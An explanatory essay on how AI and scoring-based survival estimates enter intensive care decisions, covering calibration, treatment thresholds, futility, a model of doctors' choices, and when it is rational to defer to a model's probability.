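# Who should decide when an AI system supplies a probability of death or survival

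## What an AI survival estimate is and which decisions it enters

A survival estimate is the probability that a person will survive a given period, or die within it. Intensive care doctors have used such estimates since the early 1980s, at first calculating them from scoring charts. Machine-learning models now compute them from patients' electronic records, and language models from doctors' notes. Doctors, families and hospital managers use these estimates to decide who gets an intensive care bed, how long to keep a patient on a ventilator, or when to talk to a patient about dying. People disagree about who should make such decisions when a machine supplies the probability.

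In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman has spent two days in intensive care with pneumonia and septic shock, an infection so severe that her blood pressure has collapsed. She is on a ventilator and cannot speak for herself. A model connected to the hospital's records estimates that she has an 8% chance of leaving hospital alive. Her doctors have to decide whether to continue treatment, her daughter wants to know what 8% means, and a patient in the emergency department needs an intensive care bed.

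### What goes in and what comes out

The oldest tools still in use are severity scores. APACHE II, from 1985, takes the worst values of 12 bodily measurements over 24 hours, adds points for age and certain chronic illnesses, and converts the total into a risk of dying in hospital. Its designers fitted it to 5,815 patients in 13 hospitals. A total of 20 to 24 points corresponds to a 40% risk of death for a medical patient and 30% for a surgical one, according to *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, a critical review of these scores by Liberski, Czajka and colleagues (2026). A later score, SAPS 3, uses 20 variables, and half of its explanatory power comes from the patient's state before admission, more than from the acute illness. SOFA, another common score, was designed to describe organ failure from day to day, and its designers cautioned against using it to estimate one patient's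 risk of death.

Machine learning models can draw on more of a patient's data. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) used 559 features of each patient's record, mostly counts of past diagnoses and summaries of laboratory results, to estimate the probability of death within 180 days. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) combined 801 features with a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its model produces 33 probabilities at once, including those of death within one day, 28 days and one year.

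Language models estimate a patient's risk of death from written text. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. The risk score was the probability the model assigned to the answer indicating death.

An agent adds a further step by selecting its own inputs. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that retrieves one record after another from a menu, stops when stopping becomes the most probable option, and then issues a probability of death. For one woman of about 61 with a brain haemorrhage, who died, the probability of death within 30 days was 55% when the agent had only the diagnosis and rose to 79% after the CT report. For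 a man of about 52 with the same diagnosis, who lived, it fell from 60% to 8% once the agent had retrieved the nurses' neurological observations (eyes open, oriented, obeying commands).

Each of these systems estimates the probability of a single event by a given date. A family may care more about whether the patient will live at home or recognise a daughter, which an 8% chance of leaving hospital alive does not measure.

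### Calibration and discrimination

A model's performance has two separate aspects, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them should die. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who die above those who survive. It is usually measured by the AUC (also written AUROC or C-statistic), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The AUC runs from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1, which is a perfect ranking.

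Suppose three models assess the same 1,000 intensive care patients, of whom 830 leave hospital alive. The counts are invented, but the 17% death rate is close to the worldwide intensive care figure of about 16% given in *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure*.

| Model | Stated chance of leaving alive | Patients | Left alive | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
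| A | 83% | 1,000 | 830 | 83% |
| B | 8% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| B | 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| B | 97% | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| C | 1% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| C | 8% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| C | 60% | 600 | 582 | 97% |

Model A gives every patient the average probability. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, and a doctor learns nothing from it about the woman with pneumonia beyond the unit's annual statistics. Model B is just as well calibrated and also separates patients, with an AUC of 0.87. Model C sorts the patients into the same three groups in the same order, so its AUC is also 0.87. But four in five of the patients to whom model C gives 8% go home, and this calibration error can't be detected from the AUC.

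Zhan and colleagues tested a language model that is close to model C. With one wording of the question, it ranked patients fairly well, with a mean AUC of 0.83, but predicted death for 69% of them when 16% died. Its yes-or-no answers were right 47% of the time, whereas predicting survival for every patient would have been right 84% of the time. A different wording reduced the predicted deaths to 36%, and moving the cut-off without changing the model raised accuracy to 86.5%.

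Both kinds of failure raise the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. In the table, model A scores 0.14, model B 0.07 and model C 0.31, so a model that ranks patients well can still give worse probabilities than using no model at all. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports real scores for patients at American hospitals outside the training data. Giving everyone the average scored 0.105. The new model's raw output scored 0.174, because its training had treated deaths and survivals as if they were equally common. After correction it scored 0.088, compared with 0.097 for the established score APACHE IVa. The corrected model's squared error was about a sixth lower than that from giving everyone the average, so most of the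 uncertainty about who would die remained.

### Whom the 8% describes

The woman will either leave hospital alive or die there. The 8% describes the group of patients who resemble her on the inputs the model happens to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this group the reference class. Liberski and colleagues point out that among patients with a well-calibrated 90% predicted mortality, about one in ten survives, and the score cannot identify which one.

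The group that an estimate describes depends on the model's inputs. Suppose that 20 of model B's 100 patients at 8% were walking unaided the week before, and that five of those 20 survive, along with three of the other 80. A model that included walking among its inputs would give the 20 a 25% chance and the other 80 about 4%. Both models would be calibrated. If the daughter knows that her mother walked to the shops last Tuesday, and the model has no field for it, she has private information, and the 8% is accurate for a wider group than the one she has in mind.

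The information these models leave out often matters. López Alcaraz and colleagues omitted current medication for simplicity, though they say an intensive care doctor would normally consider it. According to *From Sentiment to Signal*, clinical notes contain judgements about whether an illness is reversible that appear nowhere in the structured record.

The hospital is also part of the reference class. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* applied one simple score to patient registries on several continents and found that the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.28 in one registry to 6.18 in another. In Hong Kong, APACHE IV ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUC of 0.889, but *Characteristics and outcomes of patients admitted to adult intensive care units* found fewer deaths than predicted at every level of severity. Until a model built in one country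 has been checked in another, its estimate of 8% may be wrong for patients there.

### How accurate models and clinicians are now

AI models rank patients by risk more accurately than the older scores do. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* (Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies covering roughly 500,000 intensive care admissions. The AI models had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.97, which was 0.04 to 0.19 above APACHE, SOFA or SAPS on the same patients. The reviewers could not combine the results on calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes, because the studies reported it too unevenly. Families need good calibration when a doctor quotes them a number.

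There are reasons to discount the headline figures somewhat. AUCs were higher in single-centre studies than in multi-centre ones. Of the 75 sepsis studies in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, 65 used past records, and 69 used data derived from MIMIC, a public database from one Boston hospital. More sophisticated methods also don't always perform much better. *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool* compared seven techniques for extremely preterm infants and got AUCs from 0.746 to 0.757, with plain logistic regression lowest by a small margin. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) tested a language-model method on intensive care patients. It scored 0.776 on a related measure, against 0.753 for a standard survival model, with overlapping margins of error.

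Clinicians rank patients by their chance of survival better than a reader of this literature might expect. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023) asked a nurse, a junior doctor and a senior doctor to estimate the chance that each of 961 ventilated patients in five European units would survive 28 days. Their AUCs were 0.74, 0.78 and 0.75 respectively. Statistical models built from up to 62 markers had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.72.

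The staff's estimates were poorly calibrated, however, because they were too pessimistic. When staff put survival between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. If the woman's own doctor had said 8%, that study's results suggest her chance was nearer 28%.

This seems to conflict with the familiar finding that doctors are too optimistic about dying patients, but that finding comes mainly from cancer and palliative care. In *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, 59% of the predictions were too long and 18% were accurate. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) found accuracy ranging from 23% to 78% across studies, and it excluded intensive care. Even in cancer, doctors are not always too optimistic. The eight oncologists in *Performance of clinician prediction of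 survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* guessed too short for 43.5% of patients and too long for 23%. Over-optimism among doctors is therefore a poor reason to discount the opinion of an intensive care doctor, who is more likely to be too pessimistic.

It is also unclear whether doctors can tell when their predictions are right. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites a cohort of 303 critically ill patients in which physicians' AUC for predicting six-month mortality was 0.76 overall and 0.90 when they felt confident. Among the oncologists, however, confidence was not significantly related to accuracy.

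Direct comparisons between models and clinicians are few and small. López Alcaraz and colleagues compared four clinicians with their model on 20 cases and four predictions, one of which was death during the stay. The clinicians did worse than the model in nine of the 16 comparisons and better in two, but 20 cases are too few to support a strong conclusion.

In a more careful study by Bao and colleagues, from November 2026, three intensive care clinicians predicted deaths in 72 cases using every available record, while the agent had retrieved only about half of the records. The researchers chose cases to over-represent the agent's errors, so its predictions of 90-day mortality were wrong in 46% of them, compared with 26% in the patient groups from which the cases came. Even on this unfavourable set, the agent's AUC did not differ detectably from that of the clinicians' averaged prediction.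 When the results were weighted to reflect the original groups, the agent's AUC was 0.90 for death within 30 days and 0.84 for death within 90 days, both within the range of the three clinicians. In 20 of the agent's 33 errors at 90 days, at least two of the clinicians were also wrong, which suggests that many of these patients' outcomes were hard to predict.

The result is evidence that the agent and the clinicians are roughly equal at ranking patients by risk from a chart. It does not establish that they would be equal at the bedside, because the clinicians never saw the patients. With only 72 cases, the study could also have missed a modest difference in either direction. Nor does the comparison show whether about 8 in 100 patients die when the agent predicts an 8% risk of death. Bao and colleagues write that a hospital would still have to set and validate its own thresholds for the mortality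 prediction.

### The decisions that estimates enter

Severity scores are in routine use, but most of the AI models are not yet. Liberski and colleagues found little evidence of regulated, everyday deployment in intensive care. People use scores, models or their own estimates for the following decisions, among others.

- Polish guidelines recommend APACHE and SAPS when a unit considers admitting an adult, and advise against admitting on a score alone.
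- The developers of the model in *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients* offer it for triage during the first 24 hours, to help find patients who may benefit from more aggressive treatment.
- Doctors draw on their estimate of a patient's chances when they decide whether to attempt resuscitation or start life support, as Boeck and colleagues note.
- A poor estimate can lead a team to propose a time-limited trial, in which everyone agrees to treat fully for a set period and then review.
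- After cardiac arrest, predictions of brain recovery feed into decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, which accounts for up to 80% of deaths in that group (and so can make the prediction look right).
- Parents and neonatal doctors weigh the chance of survival when they discuss intensive care for an extremely preterm baby.
- Liver transplant programmes in the United States rank candidates largely by a score for their risk of dying on the waiting list.
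- Cancer clinics can use a model to pick out patients for a conversation about goals and end-of-life wishes.
- At discharge, oncology teams judge how soon to see a patient again and whether talk of supportive care can wait.
- Managers can plan nursing and surgery around expected deaths and discharges, a use that Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Predictive Models of Mortality and Time-to-Discharge for Improved Outcome Assessment*, had in view.
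- Health systems compare hospitals by setting actual deaths against predicted ones, the purpose for which the classic scores are best suited.

### Four roles inside "who decides"

People who ask who should decide about the woman with the 8% estimate may be asking about any of four roles. A person or a model estimates her chance. Someone sets the treatment threshold, the probability of survival above which treatment is worth its burdens. Someone authorises the act by signing the order to continue or withdraw the ventilator. Someone answers for it afterwards to the daughter, the hospital and perhaps a court. A senior doctor working without a model may fill all four roles in one ward round, which is why people use the single word "decide" for all of them.

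A model can estimate the risk of death while clinicians still make the decisions. In a study by Parikh and colleagues, an algorithm estimated six-month mortality for patients at a community cancer practice. The clinicians in the study agreed on a threshold of 30%, informed by an earlier analysis of a similar tool. Fifteen clinicians then reviewed weekly lists of patients above that threshold and judged whether each was appropriate for a conversation about goals and end-of-life preferences. They said yes for 100 of the 171 patients they assessed. The average predicted risk was nearly the same for the patients they accepted (67%) as for the rest of the list (64%), so the clinicians apparently did not base their judgments on the size of the estimate.

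Choosing the threshold is the role most likely to pass to someone else without anyone noticing. Decision2Care orders a test whenever the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5. Its developers chose that number, and a doctor who lets the order stand has accepted their view of how sure one ought to be. For a blood test this hardly matters. But a hospital that programmed an alert to suggest palliative care at any survival estimate below 10% would also be choosing a threshold for the woman on the ventilator. Her doctors might take the alert for a medical finding when it was partly a judgement about what her life was worth to her.

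The person who authorises a decision is usually also responsible for it, but the use of an AI model can make that connection less clear. According to de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, AI in intensive care is legally a support tool with no autonomy of its own, and responsibility depends on the degree of human oversight, the system's intended use and the jurisdiction. Bao and colleagues report that the American Medical Association has proposed that developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility. A software company could then be partly responsible for an order that only the doctor at the bedside had the authority to sign.

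## Turning a probability into a choice

To decide whether to continue the woman's treatment, her doctors need to know more than her 8% chance of leaving hospital alive. They also need to know how much survival would be worth to her, and how bad it would be for her to die in intensive care after more days on a ventilator. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, showed how to combine a probability with such values. They were writing about doctors who must choose a treatment when unsure of the diagnosis, but the same reasoning gives a threshold for survival, the chance above which continuing treatment is the better choice.

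### The treatment threshold

The original model compares four outcomes, since a patient may or may not have the disease and may or may not get the treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the model with a utility for each outcome, a number for how good it is for the patient. The benefit B is the difference treatment makes to a patient with the disease, and the harm H is the difference it makes to a patient without it, who gets only the side effects.

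For intensive care, "has the disease" becomes "will survive if treatment continues". Take a patient who will certainly die without the ventilator. If treatment saves her, she gains B, the value to her of the life she goes on to have, less what she went through to get it. If she dies anyway, she has borne H, which is the extra suffering and a worse death than comfort care would have given her. When her probability of survival is p, continuing treatment has an expected gain over stopping of

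pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive when

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so nobody has to put a price on a year of life to use it.

Suppose the woman with pneumonia has always said that she would put up with nearly anything for a chance of getting home, and that survival is worth 30 times the burden to her. Her threshold is 1/31, or about 3%. At 8%, her expected gain in units of H is 0.08 × 30 − 0.92 = 1.48, so treatment should continue. The model also gives 8% for a man of the same age. He has been on a ventilator before and hated it, and he expects to go home too breathless to leave his flat. If survival is worth five times the burden to him, his threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. His expected gain is 0.08 × 5 − 0.92 = −0.52, so treatment should stop. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated for both of them, a hospital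 that followed one rule for every patient at 8% would make the wrong choice for one of them.

The formula can also be used to find how much someone must value survival for continuing to be the right choice. At an 8% chance of survival, they must value it at more than 11.5 times the burden (0.92 divided by 0.08).

The p in the formula is the chance of survival with treatment, and a model fitted to patients whose doctors often stopped treatment may underestimate it. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the utilities. A doctor who rates the benefit of survival as small because survival is unlikely counts that low chance twice, since p already includes it.

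Patients can weigh the same outcomes differently enough to change the treatment decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues analyzed whether patients should keep taking a blood thinner, which prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding. Some patients thought a clot was as bad as a major bleed, while others would have accepted 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. With the same drug and the same trial results, treatment was justified for the first group once the risk of another clot reached 5.9%, and for the second once it reached 0.3%.

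### Measuring the burden

Donaldson (2021), in *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment*, collected what survivors remember of intensive care. In the studies he cites, 52% recalled pain, between 62% and 76% recalled thirst, and more than a third had thought they were dying. He argues that patients who die in intensive care probably have similar experiences, and lose the quieter death that palliative care could have given them. About 76% of survivors said they would choose ventilation again, but they had benefited from treatment, and the patients who went through it and died can't be asked.

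One way to find a person's ratio is to ask about chances directly. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard gamble, which offers a choice between living in poor health for certain and a gamble between good health and death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference. A similar question for intensive care would be how low the chance of survival could fall before the patient wanted to stop treatment. Someone who answers 5% has valued survival at 19 times the burden. Yu and colleagues caution that such answers shift with the wording and the setting. For hospice referral, *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* instead starts with a model's probability that a patient will die within six months, then works out the decision-maker's preferences from how much they would regret each possible mistake.

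Doctors can also put off the choice. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a middle range of probabilities in which a doctor should test before deciding whether to treat. A time-limited trial serves a similar purpose in intensive care. Three more days on the ventilator might show that the woman's chance is nearer 25%, or nearer 2%. The trial is worthwhile only if its result could move her chance across her threshold, and the three days add to her burden. For this reason, Donaldson objects to offering trials to everyone. Some doctors have suggested them for patients with a 5% chance of survival, 19 in 20 of whom would bear the burden and die.

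### What doctors mean by futile

When a family asks for treatment that doctors think pointless, doctors often call it futile. The word covers several different judgements, and a survival estimate bears on each differently.

Quantitative futility means that the chance of success is too low. In an influential 1990 definition, the physician Lawrence Schneiderman and his colleagues put the limit at 1%. Another version, which *Experts' attitudes towards medical futility* used in a survey of Japanese bioethicists, calls a treatment futile if it failed in the last 100 cases. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a treatment that saves 3% of patients will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. Trauma doctors sometimes stop treatment at a much higher chance of survival. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* mentions cut-offs of 90% or 95% predicted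 mortality. The woman has an 8% chance of survival, so her treatment would be futile under the 90% rule but not under the 95% rule.

Qualitative futility means that the treatment might work but would leave the patient in a state not worth having. Schneiderman's group meant treatment that only preserves unconsciousness or that leaves the patient permanently dependent on intensive care. An estimate of survival doesn't help with this judgement, because a patient may have a 90% chance of living for a year but no chance of waking.

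Rationing is a different reason for refusing, because the burden falls on other patients. Wilkinson, Petrou and Savulescu (2018), in *Expensive care?*, asked what would follow if intensive care had to meet the standard that Britain's health service applies to new drugs. That standard uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. The lowest acceptable chance of survival is then the cost of treatment divided by three things multiplied together: the price limit per QALY, the years a survivor can expect, and the quality of those years. They assumed 20 days of intensive care at £1,300 a day, a limit of £30,000 and ten years in full health:

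26,000 / (30,000 × 10 × 1) ≈ 9%

American costs and a limit of $100,000 gave 6%. For a newborn with 70 years ahead the threshold was about 1%.

At 8%, the woman falls just short of the British figure. But the British government has since raised the limit, and NICE, the body that assesses whether new medicines are worth their price, now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000. At £35,000, the same calculation gives about 7%, so she qualifies. The comparison is rough, because the intensive care costs are old and NICE applies its limit to medicines and other technologies, not to individual patients. Still, a threshold that could decide her treatment changed for reasons unrelated to her illness. NICE describes the new thresholds as a way to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy.

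These judgements call for different conversations with the daughter. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), doctors don't always separate them, and sometimes tell a family that treatment is futile when the main reason is its cost. Partly to prevent such confusion, five critical care societies agreed in 2015 to limit the word "futile" to treatment that cannot achieve its physiological aim. They use "potentially inappropriate" for treatment that might work but that clinicians think they should refuse on other ethical grounds. By that definition of "futile", the woman's ventilator is not futile at 8%, and would not be at 1%.

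### Why a 1% cut-off is a value judgement

Any cut-off implies a ratio of benefit to burden. A doctor who stops treatment when the chance of survival is below 1% values survival at 99 times the burden of treatment. A 10% cut-off implies a ratio of nine, and a 50% cut-off implies that the two are equal. Survival data cannot show which ratio is right.

One cut-off cannot suit every treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a cheap, harmless drug might be worth giving for a one in 100,000 chance of saving a life, while a 15% chance might not justify a treatment that is dangerous, painful and very expensive.

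People disagree widely about how low a chance of success makes treatment futile. Kadooka, Asai and Bito (2012), in *Can physicians’ judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, asked Japanese doctors and laypeople to complete the sentence "If the likelihood of success is under ___%, I would judge the treatment futile." Doctors' answers ranged from 0 to 80% and laypeople's from 0 to 95%, with a median of 10% in both groups. About 41% of the doctors and a third of the laypeople gave no number.

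Professionals in the same field disagree too. In *Healthcare professionals interpersonal variability and determinants of medical decision thresholds*, staff at a French perinatal centre gave the chance of survival without severe illness below which they would rule out active treatment for an extremely preterm baby. The median was 15%, but five people would never rule it out and one would do so at anything under 70%. In *Medical Professionals' Treatment Decisions for Critical Patients With Ambiguous Treatment Wishes*, which concerned a single adult patient, the average cut-off was 21% among intensive care doctors and 36% among intensive care nurses. If staff applied their own cut-offs, a patient's treatment would depend on who was on duty.

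Some of this spread may come from distrust of the number rather than different values. *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (Kon, Shepard and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which 32% of patients' relatives would continue life support if the doctor gave a chance below 1%, and 18% would continue at 0%. Continuing at 0% makes no sense in the threshold formula, however much one values survival. But 40% of the relatives did not believe doctors can accurately predict 0% survival. To them the doctor's "zero" was a small chance, so they may have been deciding consistently.

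### Can AI help to settle a dispute about futility?

Prince and colleagues, who are mostly philosophers and ethicists, argue that AI can supply better facts for judging whether treatment is futile, whichever idea of futility a hospital uses. A model can estimate survival for a quantitative judgement or the cost of care for a rationing one. For a qualitative judgement, software could set out where doctor and family agree and differ, or predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted. But they argue that people must decide what chance of benefit is too low, because that is a question of value. They also say that a model must be at least as accurate as the people who now make the prediction, and that even then its output should not settle the decision by itself, because doctors or courts must keep final responsibility.

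The division between facts and standards matches the formula, in which a model can supply p and only a person can supply the ratio of B to H. The formula also shows that a better prediction ends a dispute only when the new estimate falls outside the range between the two people's thresholds, or when they were really arguing about the prognosis. Suppose the daughter thinks a 3% chance is enough for her mother and the senior doctor would want 17%. At 8% they disagree. A model that also included data on whether patients had been walking unaided the week before might give her mother 25%, as in the earlier example, and then both would continue. If it gave 4%, they would still disagree.

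A model whose estimate differs from the doctor's can add a third position to a disagreement between the doctor and the patient or family. Prince and colleagues argue that how to resolve this depends on the hospital's approach. If the hospital gives priority to medical opinion, the more accurate forecast should carry more weight. If it gives priority to the patient's wishes, doctors should raise a forecast of a poor outcome with the patient or family as a reason to reconsider.

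Their argument is weaker when they move from prognosis to other tools. They suggest that a hospital could survey its community about end-of-life treatment and use a model to assess whether a family's request is reasonable by comparison. But someone has to decide how unusual a request must be before it counts as unreasonable, and a family could fail the test just because it belongs to a minority religion. They also describe ranking patients on cost and on likelihood of success, then multiplying the two ranks into one index. This sets how much cost counts relative to success, which is a moral choice even if a programmer makes it. Prince and colleagues accept that rationing models need a prior decision about what is fair.

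"Final responsibility" can also mean very little. Prince and colleagues write that where professionals have agreed on a threshold for withholding treatment without consent, AI predictions would give the decision a firmer basis. Suppose a hospital sets the threshold at a 10% chance of survival (some professional bodies publish survival bands for similar purposes) and the model gives the woman 8%. The doctor who signs the order is responsible for it but has little left to decide, because a committee chose the threshold and the model produced the estimate. If that estimate were three percentage points too low, correcting it would reverse the outcome. To exercise real responsibility, the doctor would need the authority and time to question both numbers.

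This is still mostly theory. Prince and colleagues say the use of AI in futility decisions is mostly at an early stage, and they recommend testing whether such tools reduce disagreements.

### A model of what doctors would do

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) built a system in Amsterdam to help intensive care doctors decide whether to continue or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The system, described in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, predicts the choice itself.

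The researchers first asked doctors at two hospitals what influences this decision, and settled on 12 criteria. These include age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, the burden of suffering, and how well the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and gut would work after intensive care. They also include whether the patient would find the expected physical disabilities acceptable. Software then combined the criteria into invented patients. Of the 75 doctors invited, 36 completed the experiment, including ten still training in the specialty. Each judged 25 cases, choosing whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The researchers used these 900 choices to estimate how strongly each criterion pushed doctors towards one option or another.

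A doctor fills in the 12 criteria for a real patient. The software adds up the weights into one score for continuing and another for a trial, with withdrawal fixed at zero. It then converts the scores into percentages and shows them on screen as the share of colleagues expected to choose each option. Colours mark the criteria that pushed the result up or down.

The published weights can be used to calculate an example by hand. The patient is 70, mildly frail and not improving, had a life expectancy of one to five years before admission, and would probably leave intensive care with moderate lung and neurological problems and mild heart problems. The table gives the predicted choices when only the patient's wishes or age change.

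| Age | Expected disabilities | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Possibly acceptable | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 70 | Most likely unacceptable | 9% | 26% | 64% |
| 55 | Possibly acceptable | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| 85 | Possibly acceptable | 23% | 40% | 37% |

For the patient of 70, the share of doctors who would continue falls from 50% to 9% because of what the patient would accept. The illness and the chance of survival stay the same. The form covers the patient's expected condition after intensive care, which assumes that the patient survives. The chance of survival is not among the 12 criteria, so two patients with survival estimates of 8% and 80% would get identical results if their forms matched.

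The 9% is therefore a forecast of doctors' behaviour, and it reflects how they weigh age, disability and a patient's wishes. It may also reflect their guesses about survival, because the cases gave no prognosis. A doctor who withdrew treatment from an 85-year-old might have thought the patient had lived long enough or assumed the patient would die anyway, and we can't tell which from the weights.

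A doctor could easily mistake this 9% for a survival estimate, since it is a low percentage on a hospital screen about a critically ill patient. The doctor might then tell the daughter that her mother had a 9% chance of living, although the system had given no such estimate. The mistake could also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of survival and, given his dislike of disability, a treatment threshold of 17%. Treatment should continue because his chance of survival is above the threshold. A doctor who reads the 9% as his chance of survival will compare it with 17% and stop treatment, counting the patient's wishes twice, once in the percentage and again in the threshold. If the family then explained that he would accept disability after all, the figure would rise to 50%, and his medical condition would appear to have improved.

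The two kinds of number also need different checks. A hospital can compare survival estimates with how many patients lived. To check the Amsterdam system, the hospital would have to ask more doctors what they would do, and close agreement would show only that the system predicts doctors' choices well.

Doctors can use the system to see what influences their own decisions. They had expected the likely length of stay to matter, but in the experiment it had no detectable effect, while age had the largest. The doctors in training gave frailty far more weight than their seniors did. A team that sees these patterns can ask whether it wants to keep deciding that way.

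Thoral and colleagues display percentages instead of a recommendation because they worry about reinforcing majority opinion. A doctor who learns that 64% of other doctors would withdraw treatment may still feel pressure to join them. The percentages come from 36 doctors at two teaching hospitals in one city, who judged patients with no named disease. Other people might choose differently, but it is unclear whether they would favour treatment more or less. In the Japanese survey, laypeople favoured treatment more often than doctors did, but Thoral and colleagues cite choice experiments like their own in which the public was more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw it. They recommend repeating their experiment with the general public and with groups representing intensive care patients.

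## When it is rational to adopt a model's probability as one's own

The threshold formula uses a probability of survival, and a doctor may have both the model's and her own. Philosophers who study deference ask when someone ought to use another's probability instead of their own. Their answer is the same for a colleague as for a machine, and it depends heavily on what the doctor knows that the model was not given.

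### Total trust

On the simplest theory, which philosophers call Reflection, deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's exact probability once you learn it. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, proposed instead that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, because you choose whose probabilities to use before you know what the expert's are.

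Suppose a doctor knows that half the patients in her unit survive, but nothing else about the next patient. She can bet £1 at even odds on survival or death. Using her own 50%, she expects to break even. A model gives half the patients an 80% chance of survival and the other half 20%, and she believes these figures are right. If she bets on the outcome the model makes more likely, she expects to win four times in five and gain an average of 0.8 × £1 − 0.2 × £1 = 60p per bet, so she should adopt the model's probability. If she thought the model had swapped the two groups, she would expect to lose 60p by following it and should not adopt its probability.

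One bet isn't enough to establish deference, because a model could be good enough for even odds and too inaccurate for long ones. Let π stand for the doctor's own probabilities and Eπ for the estimates she bases on them. Let E(X) be the model's estimate of some quantity X, which she has not yet seen. She totally trusts the model if, for every quantity X and every number t,

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

In words, if she learned only that the model's estimate was at least t, her own estimate would also be at least t. For survival, X is 1 if the patient lives and 0 if the patient dies, so the estimates are probabilities. Trusting the model on this one question then takes two conditions:

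π(survives | model gives t or more) ≥ t

π(survives | model gives t or less) ≤ t

Suppose the doctor would treat everyone based on her own probability. Following the model would change her decision only for patients whose estimates fall below the treatment threshold. Under the second condition, she would also put that group's chance of survival below the threshold, so she should be content to stop treating them. The first condition covers the opposite case, in which she would have treated nobody.

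Dorst and colleagues proved that totally trusting an expert on everything is equivalent to preferring the expert's probabilities for every decision, and to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A better result on one measure is therefore not enough for total trust. Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that a doctor gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% chance of surviving. A model gives 500 of them a 90% chance, and 400 of those survive. It gives the other 500 a 40% chance, and they all die. The model is more accurate by Brier score, with 0.165 against the doctor's 0.24. But if a dangerous operation is worthwhile only when the chance of survival is above 85%, the doctor would correctly operate on nobody, while following the model would mean operating on 500 people whose real chance is 80%. A hospital that picks a model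 for its Brier score should therefore also check the model's predictions near the threshold that doctors will apply.

Most deference is limited to certain questions. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, people trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. A doctor could likewise trust a model about whether a patient will survive to discharge but not about whether the patient will live at home.

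Trusting a model with the decision on a single question doesn't always mean believing its probability. Suppose a model gives 250 patients a 100% chance of survival, 500 patients 60% and 250 patients zero. Everyone in the top group lives, half of the middle group live, and everyone in the bottom group dies. A doctor who would otherwise have given everyone 50% does better by following the model at any threshold. But if she knows this record, she should believe 50% when the model gives 60%, and she would do better still by using the corrected probability.

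### What calibration leaves out

Now suppose the model needs no correction. It gives 1,000 patients a 10% chance of surviving with treatment, and when all are treated, 100 survive. A doctor at the bedside can see a sign the model has no data on, such as the patient gripping a hand when asked.

| Bedside sign | Patients | Survive if treated | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 200 | 70 | 35% |
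| Absent | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The treatment threshold is 20%, which means that survival is worth four times the burden of treatment. If the doctors defer to the model, they treat none of these 200 patients, even though treatment would have been worthwhile for them. Counting one patient's burden as 1, treating the 200 would have brought a net gain of 70 × 4 − 130 = 150.

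The model is perfectly calibrated throughout. A doctor who knows only the model's record and has not examined the patient should adopt the 10%. Once she has seen the sign, her probability is 35%. Learning that the model gives 10% should not change it, because 35% is already the probability for patients who have the sign and to whom the model gives 10%. The second condition for total trust now fails. She can also expect to be more accurate than the model, since giving 35% to patients with the sign and 3.75% to those without it produces a Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.090 for giving everyone 10%.

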